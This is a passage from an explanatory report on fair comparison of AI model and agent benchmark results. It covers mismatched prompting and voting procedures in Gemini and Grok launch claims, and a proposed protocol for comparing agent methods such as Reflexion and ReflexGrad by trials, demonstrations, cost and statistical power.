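With CoT@32 (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), the model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, the program submits that answer. Otherwise it submits the answer the model gives without any reasoning. The developers chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

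The report's text compares Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with CoT@32 to a previous best of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's score with five examples. From these two numbers alone, GPT-4's score with CoT@32 could have been anywhere from 86.4% to 100%, assuming the procedure didn't lower its score. Gemini Ultra's score with five examples could have been anything up to about 90%, assuming CoT@32 was the more favourable procedure. Google's table includes both missing scores, and the model that ranks higher under one procedure ranks lower under the other.

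This happened because CoT@32 raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9. Google ran the GPT-4 test itself, using the procedure that worked best for Gemini Ultra. A procedure chosen for GPT-4 might have raised its score more.

Whether Gemini Ultra beat human experts, who score 89.8% on MMLU, also depended on the procedure. *Gemini* presents Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat them, but it scored 6 points below them when given five examples.

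For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the text reports 94.4% for Gemini Ultra and a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". According to the table, however, Gemini Ultra's score is a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92% was obtained after fine-tuning, with five worked examples in the prompt. A reader who relied on the text would think the comparison was matched.

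Training data changed another ranking. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Gemini Ultra 87.8% with ten examples. Google then trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred more steps on web pages related to the benchmark's training questions. This version scored 96.0% with one example, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Google left the higher score out of its main table because it considered the result too sensitive to the training data.

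The MMLU comparison for the smaller Gemini Pro had a similar problem. Google's table lists Gemini Pro at 79.1% with a vote over eight answers and GPT-3.5 at 70% with five examples. With five examples, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%, so most of the 9-point lead came from the difference in procedure. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent evaluation, found Gemini Pro slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. In that test, Gemini Pro chose the last option, D, far too often.

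### One answer or 64: the dispute over Grok 3

xAI tested its Grok 3 models on the 2025 AIME, held days before the models launched that February. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives a score of 93.3% for Grok 3 with "cons@64", a majority vote over 64 answers to each question. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected to the comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini, which had only one answer per question.

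| Model | One answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not given |

When each model gives one answer per question, o3-mini leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points and Grok 3 mini by 4.6. o3-mini's score of 86.6% came from MathArena, an outside test, and OpenAI later published a chart with nearly the same figure, 86.5%.

It is unknown how the two models would rank with 64 answers each. If voting doesn't hurt o3-mini, it would score between 86.6% and 100%, so Grok 3 could be anywhere from 6.7 points behind to 6.7 points ahead. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so 6.7 points is only two questions.

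xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had only done what OpenAI did. OpenAI's charts did mix the two kinds of score. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes a caption from the launch of OpenAI's o1 model, according to which solid bars show single answers and shaded areas show the majority vote over 64. OpenAI used the same shading in its chart for o3-mini.

In OpenAI's comparison, as Data Phoenix explains, o3-mini with one answer beat o1 with 64. If voting didn't lower o1's score, o3-mini would also win with one answer each. xAI's chart doesn't support this kind of conclusion because the winning model had the extra answers.

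The dispute concerned only one of xAI's benchmarks. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Grok 3's reasoning models also beat o3-mini on the previous year's AIME and on tests of science and coding, but notes that the Grok models used a "large but unspecified amount of computation". These leads are therefore also hard to interpret.

### When a buyer wants each system at its best

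A matched comparison suits researchers who want to know whether a method works. Someone choosing a product may want to compare each system as they would actually use it, with all the examples, tools and attempts that they can provide. For a buyer with a budget of c per task, the relevant figure is

S*(c) = the highest S(method, model, d, T, tasks) that costs at most c

where d and T are numbers of demonstrations and trials that the buyer can supply. The best d and T may differ from one system to the next. Forcing every system to run without examples could then be misleading, because it would penalise a system for lacking something that the buyer has.

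Grok 4's launch in July 2025 shows what such a comparison has to include. Scientific American reports these scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 with tools | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, several agents | 44.4% |
| Google's Gemini Pro with tools | 26.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 with tools | 24.9% |

Someone who wants the most correct answers can reasonably compare Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% with Gemini Pro's 26.9%. But Heavy scored only 5.8 points higher than ordinary Grok 4 with tools, and it cost $300 a month instead of $30. A researcher would compare ordinary Grok 4 with Gemini Pro when both had tools, in which case Grok 4 led by 11.7 points. Grok 4 without tools scored slightly lower than Gemini Pro with them, but that doesn't show which model is better under equal conditions.

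Tools can make a test much easier. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME with one answer per question when it could run Python. OpenAI warns that such results "should not be compared" with those of models without tools. The score with Python is still the useful one for a customer who only wants problems solved, but it is a poor measure of how well the model does mathematics unaided.

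A table of best scores can also favour competitors. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a post on an anonymous blog, examines xAI's August 2026 launch page for Grok 4.6, which compares four models on ten benchmarks. According to the page's footnote, xAI gave competitors' models "the best of self-reported or publicly available results", and competitors had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. If xAI didn't choose its own scores in the same way, its three wins are stronger evidence than its seven losses. The footnote doesn't give the tools, attempts or cost behind each score, so a buyer can't tell what it would take to reproduce them.

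For the household agents, the choice between ReflAct and ReflexGrad depends on whether a solved example is available. On Qwen-3-8B, ReflAct with one example beat ReflexGrad by 5.2 points and used about a tenth as many model calls. Over a thousand tasks, ReflexGrad would make about 90,000 more calls and solve about 50 fewer tasks. A person can write out a solved example in a few minutes, so ReflAct is the better choice for anyone who can do that.

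ReflexGrad could be worth its extra cost on tasks that nobody has solved yet, where there is no example to give the agent. Judging this requires ReflAct's score without an example, which Kadu and Krishnan don't report. If ReflAct would lose less than 5.2 points without the example, it would be the better choice for those tasks too.

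## What would a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison mostly requires running every method under every condition of interest, on the same model and tasks. The only way to get a missing result, such as ReflAct's score when given no example, is to run the agent.

### A protocol in eight steps

1. Decide whether the question is about a method, which requires holding everything else constant, or about whole systems at their best, which is what a buyer needs to know. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, makes a similar distinction. Scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find out what a model can do. The remaining steps are for comparing methods.

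2. Fix the model, tasks, step budget, list of valid actions and success check, because a change in any of them can move a score as much as a new method does. Helper models count too. The first ReflexGrad used GPT-5 for its main decisions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to check subgoals and compress memories. Timing also matters. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a provider that replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Alternating between methods, instead of finishing one before starting the next, spreads the effect of such a change across all of them.

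3. Run every method both with and without demonstrations. The examples should be the same for all methods, and they must not come from the test tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing a few-shot agent from the official τ-bench code before they discovered that its examples included test tasks. They had to discard the results. If a program makes several kinds of model call, the researcher also has to decide which calls receive the examples. The call that chooses the next action is the natural place, since that is where ReAct has them.

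4. Give every method the same number of trials, and report cumulative success after each one, including the first. Each reset must clear everything that the method isn't supposed to carry over. In KernelBench, a test of programming for graphics chips, correct answers stayed in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite this case as a reason to clean up between tasks.

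5. Add retry without memory for every method that learns between trials. Without it, the value of learning can't be separated from the value of another chance.

6. Record model calls, input tokens, output tokens and cost, with the date of the prices. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a cost in dollars soon goes out of date.

7. Repeat the whole experiment and compare the methods task by task, with a 95% interval for each difference. Technical failures need a rule of their own. If an agent hits a provider's rate limit and stops without reporting an error, the log shows an ordinary failure. Such episodes should run again, whichever method they belong to.

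8. Fix the main comparison, the settings and the number of runs before looking at any test result. All methods should get the same amount of tuning on separate development tasks. Otherwise the new method usually gets more, because its developers know it best and want it to work.

Another check that takes almost no effort is to test an agent that does nothing. Such an agent succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, because some of the requests were impossible and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as the correct response to them.

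### Why a one-trial match is unfair to Reflexion

With only one trial, Reflexion never reads a reflection, so

S(Reflexion, model, d, 1, tasks) ≈ S(ReAct, model, d, 1, tasks)

for any number of demonstrations d. The two can differ only by chance and by Reflexion's rule for abandoning stuck runs. A table that compares ReflexGrad with Reflexion after one trial is therefore really comparing ReflexGrad with ReAct. That is a valid test of first exposure, but it contains no evidence about whether Reflexion's reflections work.

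The revision's "Reflexion-only" agent can't replace Reflexion as a baseline either, because it reflects during the trial rather than between trials. It is still a reasonable way to test one part of ReflexGrad.

The reverse problem arises when ReflexGrad gets several trials. The revised agent clears its memory after each episode, so every further trial is a plain retry. Its cumulative success may rise more slowly than Reflexion's simply because it has no way to learn between trials. A researcher could add one, because what an agent does within a trial and what it carries to the next are separate choices:

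| Within a trial | Plain retries between trials | Reflections between trials |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | retry baseline | Reflexion |
| ReflexGrad | ReflexGrad as published | a new combination |

Comparing the rows shows what ReflexGrad's processes add within a trial, and comparing the columns shows what reflections add between trials. Kim and colleagues tested one such combination, ReflAct with Reflexion's outer loop, but did not report results for ReflAct with plain retries. The combination could therefore have solved two more tasks only because it had more attempts.

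The whole curve of cumulative success is fairer to both kinds of agent than any single point on it, because it shows first-trial success as well as the gain from further trials. If one number has to summarise it, Bai and colleagues use the average trial on which the agent first succeeds, counting an unsolved task as T + 1. This follows directly from the curve:

AvgT@T = 1 + Σ_t (1 − SR@t), for t = 1 to T

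In their ALFWorld test, this average was 2.70 for the agent that always saw its reflections and 2.95 for the agent that never did, although the two agents had almost the same final success rate.

### Equal trials or equal computation?

On Qwen-3-8B, ReflexGrad makes about 100 model calls per trial and ReAct makes about 10. A comparison with one trial each therefore gives ReflexGrad about ten times as many calls. Allowing each method 100 calls would give ReAct about ten trials.

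These two ways of matching could easily produce different winners. In the revision, ReflexGrad without a demonstration scored 9.7 points higher than ReAct with a demonstration, on one trial each. Bai and colleagues tested another model on ALFWorld and found that five plain retries raised the success rate by 17.9 points. Nobody has published a test of ReAct with nine retries on Qwen-3-8B, but if those retries added even 10 points, ReAct would overtake ReflexGrad with the same number of calls.

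Whether a fair comparison should match the number of trials or the number of calls depends on which is more limited. An agent that sends emails or spends money may not be able to undo a failed attempt, so the number of trials matters more. An agent working on a program with a reliable test suite can easily start over, so the number of calls matters more.

A paper can let readers compare methods at equal trials or at equal computation by plotting cumulative success against the average number of tokens used, with a mark at the end of each trial. Tokens measure computation better than calls do, since one call may contain a short command and another a long history. Input and output tokens need separate counts because their prices differ. For GPT-5 in September 2025, a million input tokens cost $1.25 and a million output tokens cost $10.

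Tokens are less useful for comparing agents that run on different models. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices on three of eight benchmarks when agents were compared by token use, but on only one when they were compared by dollar cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs for people choosing a product and more stable measures for people studying a model. Prices fall over time, and a large company may be able to charge less for reasons unrelated to its model's design. But buyers who rely on a technical proxy can misjudge what they will pay. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use about the same number of parameters to process each token.

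Demonstrations also add to the cost, because the agent resends them with every call. Kapoor and colleagues tested a question-answering agent whose default setup put up to eight demonstrations in each prompt. They then searched for a set of demonstrations and settings that would keep accuracy high and prompts short. This cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. A comparison with and without demonstrations should therefore report the cost of both versions, including the cost of finding the demonstrations.

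### A worked design: three methods, 134 tasks, six trials

Suppose a researcher compares ReAct with plain retries, Reflexion, and ReflexGrad with plain retries. Each method runs with no demonstrations and with two, on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, with up to six trials per task. One run of the experiment then needs at most

3 methods × 2 demonstration settings × 134 tasks × 6 trials = 4,824 episodes

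The real number is much lower if each agent stops at its first success. For N tasks, the expected number of episodes is

N × [1 + Σ_t (1 − SR@t)], for t = 1 to T − 1

At the success rates Bai and colleagues measured on ALFWorld, an agent with reflections would then need 330 episodes and one with plain retries 361, instead of 804 each. ReAct and Reflexion can also share their first trial, which saves 134 episodes per demonstration setting. If ReflexGrad needs about 345 episodes per setting, the average of the other two, the total is about 1,800.

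Bai and colleagues saved even more trials in their main experiment. Running five methods on 2,220 cases with a shared first trial could have taken 57,720 trials, but early stopping reduced this to 16,946.

When trials stop at the first success, the agent never repeats a task it has solved, so the results don't measure how reliably it would solve that task again. A researcher who wants pass^k needs separate runs without early stopping.

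#### How large a difference could it detect?

The same ALFWorld test gives a rough answer. After six trials, the agent with reflections had solved 15 tasks that the agent without them had not, and the agent without them had solved 13 that the other had not. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(15 + 13 − 2²/134) / 134 ≈ 3.9 points

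An observed lead of about 8 points would be statistically significant. However, a true lead of 8 points would produce a significant result only about half the time, because chance would often make the observed lead smaller. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points.

Repeating the experiment five times would lower this threshold to between 5 and 11 points. It would be 5 if all the disagreements between the agents came from noise between runs, and 11 if they all came from lasting differences in which tasks each can solve. With a single run, detecting a 5-point lead would take about 650 tasks.

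These figures are probably optimistic for ReflexGrad against Reflexion. The two agents in the ALFWorld test shared a first trial, so they had the same results on the 76 tasks solved in it. Agents with separate first trials are likely to differ on more tasks, which makes the difference between their scores noisier.

Showing that demonstrations help one method more than another is harder still, because it requires comparing two differences. If each difference has a standard error of 3.9 points and they are independent, the smallest effect that one run can detect is about 16 points. One run could therefore detect an effect as large as the 22 points that Shinn and colleagues reported for reflections, but not one as small as ReflexGrad's 2.7-point lead over LATS.

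A regression model can use all the results at once instead of one pair of methods at a time:

log-odds of success = method + demonstrations + (method × demonstrations) + task

The third term measures whether demonstrations help some methods more than others, and the last accounts for some tasks being harder than others. Models of this type are called generalized linear mixed models. In its publication AI 800-3, the US standards institute NIST applied them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

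#### What would it cost?

ReflexGrad's many calls account for most of the cost. The estimate below assumes 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call. The output figure is roughly what Kadu and Krishnan give for GPT-5's reasoning at medium effort. At September 2025 prices, one such call costs 1.25 cents.

| Method | Episodes per run | Calls per episode | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with plain retries | 722 | 10 | $90 |
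| Reflexion, after the shared first trial | 392 | 11 | $54 |
| ReflexGrad with plain retries | 690 | 100 | $863 |
| Total | 1,804 | | about $1,000 |

Five runs would cost about $5,000. This estimate depends on its assumptions, and a newer model could cost several times more or less. As a rough check, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 episodes for their leaderboard, or $1.84 each. At that rate, five runs would cost about $17,000, but most of their tasks involved much more text than a household chore in ALFWorld.

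### What to do when older methods can't be rerun

Most prompting methods are cheap to rerun. ReflAct differs from ReAct by one instruction. Testing it on all 134 tasks, with and without a demonstration, would take 268 episodes and cost about $34 on the assumptions above. The first version of the ReflexGrad preprint also lacked a test of plain GPT-5 on its nine tasks, which would have cost about a dollar.

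Some results are harder to reproduce because the original model may no longer be available, as can happen with the GPT-3 version behind Reflexion, or because the method requires training, as A3T does. An author can still print the published scores but should put those from each source in a separate block of the table. Every row should give the demonstrations, trials, model and tasks, and the author should rank methods only within a block. If the original paper tested a simpler baseline under the same conditions, the block should include it to show what the method added.

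Here is the November 2025 table rebuilt on those rules:

| Source of the results | Method | Success | Demonstrations | Trials | Model | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadu and Krishnan | Reflexion-Only | 33% | 0 | 1 | GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini | 9 |
| | TextGrad-Only | 44% | 0 | 1 | GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini | 9 |
| | ReflexGrad | 67% | 0 | 1 | GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini | 9 |
| Shinn and colleagues | Retry without memory | about 75% | 2 | up to 12 | GPT-3 | 134 |
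| | Reflexion | 97% | 2 | up to 12 | GPT-3 | 134 |
| Zeng and colleagues | ReAct | 91.8% | some | 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 134 |
| | REBACT | 98.5% | some | 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 134 |
| Kim and colleagues | ReAct | 85.1% | 1 | 1 | GPT-4o | 134 |
| | ReflAct | 93.3% | 1 | 1 | GPT-4o | 134 |
| Yang and colleagues | A3T | 96% | fine-tuned on 600 games | 1 | Mistral-7B | 134 |

In the original table, the columns for repeated actions and for agreement between ReflexGrad's components were empty for the four older methods. The new columns give the information needed to interpret the success rates. The table omits a fourth variant of ReflexGrad, whose listed success rate of 50% is impossible with nine tasks.

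The useful comparisons are those within blocks. Readers can't use gains over baseline to rank methods from different blocks, because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. REBACT's baseline scored 91.8%, so the most it could gain was 8.2 points.

In this first version, Kadu and Krishnan included a matched comparison in a separate table, where they tested the variants without demonstrations, as they did the full agent. They should have based the paper's headline claim on that table, with more tasks, instead of on the comparison with older methods.

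### What existing guidance covers

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* addresses one large source of unmatched comparisons, the testing of different models with different agent programs. Only two of its nine benchmarks had ever been used to test four or more of its nine models with the same program. Its software runs the same program on different models and records tokens and costs. On one set of web tasks, two agents scored within two points of each other, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

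The software accepts any agent that takes a task and returns an answer. Whoever writes the agent therefore decides whether to use demonstrations and retries, and the leaderboard doesn't require one version with them and another without. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues do insist that examples be kept completely separate from test data. They ran most evaluations only once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so most scores have no confidence intervals.

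Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, meant for people who build or assess benchmarks, covers whether tasks are solvable, whether the success check works, and whether developers report their benchmark's flaws. Several of its checks belong in any fair comparison, such as a clean environment for each task, measures of statistical significance, and results for people and for trivial agents. None of the ten benchmarks the team assessed met every reporting criterion, and SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, BIRD and Cybench lacked measures of statistical significance. But the checklist has no item on demonstrations or the number of trials, so a benchmark could pass every check and still have a leaderboard that mixes results from one attempt with results from twelve.

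Government guidance is newer and more general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance covering both language models and agents, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists the number of trials per test item as a setting and treats the choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also recommends documenting the settings and considering whether to release results for each item, which would let other researchers run paired tests.

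NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and gives similar advice about balancing the number of trials against cost. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and to Zhu and colleagues, among others.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they use five per task in their own work. Repeated runs would help with noise and show how consistent an agent is. They wouldn't settle how to compare Reflexion with a one-trial agent, because five independent runs of Reflexion could each contain twelve trials. A standard for agents would have to specify both the number of runs and the number of trials allowed in each run.
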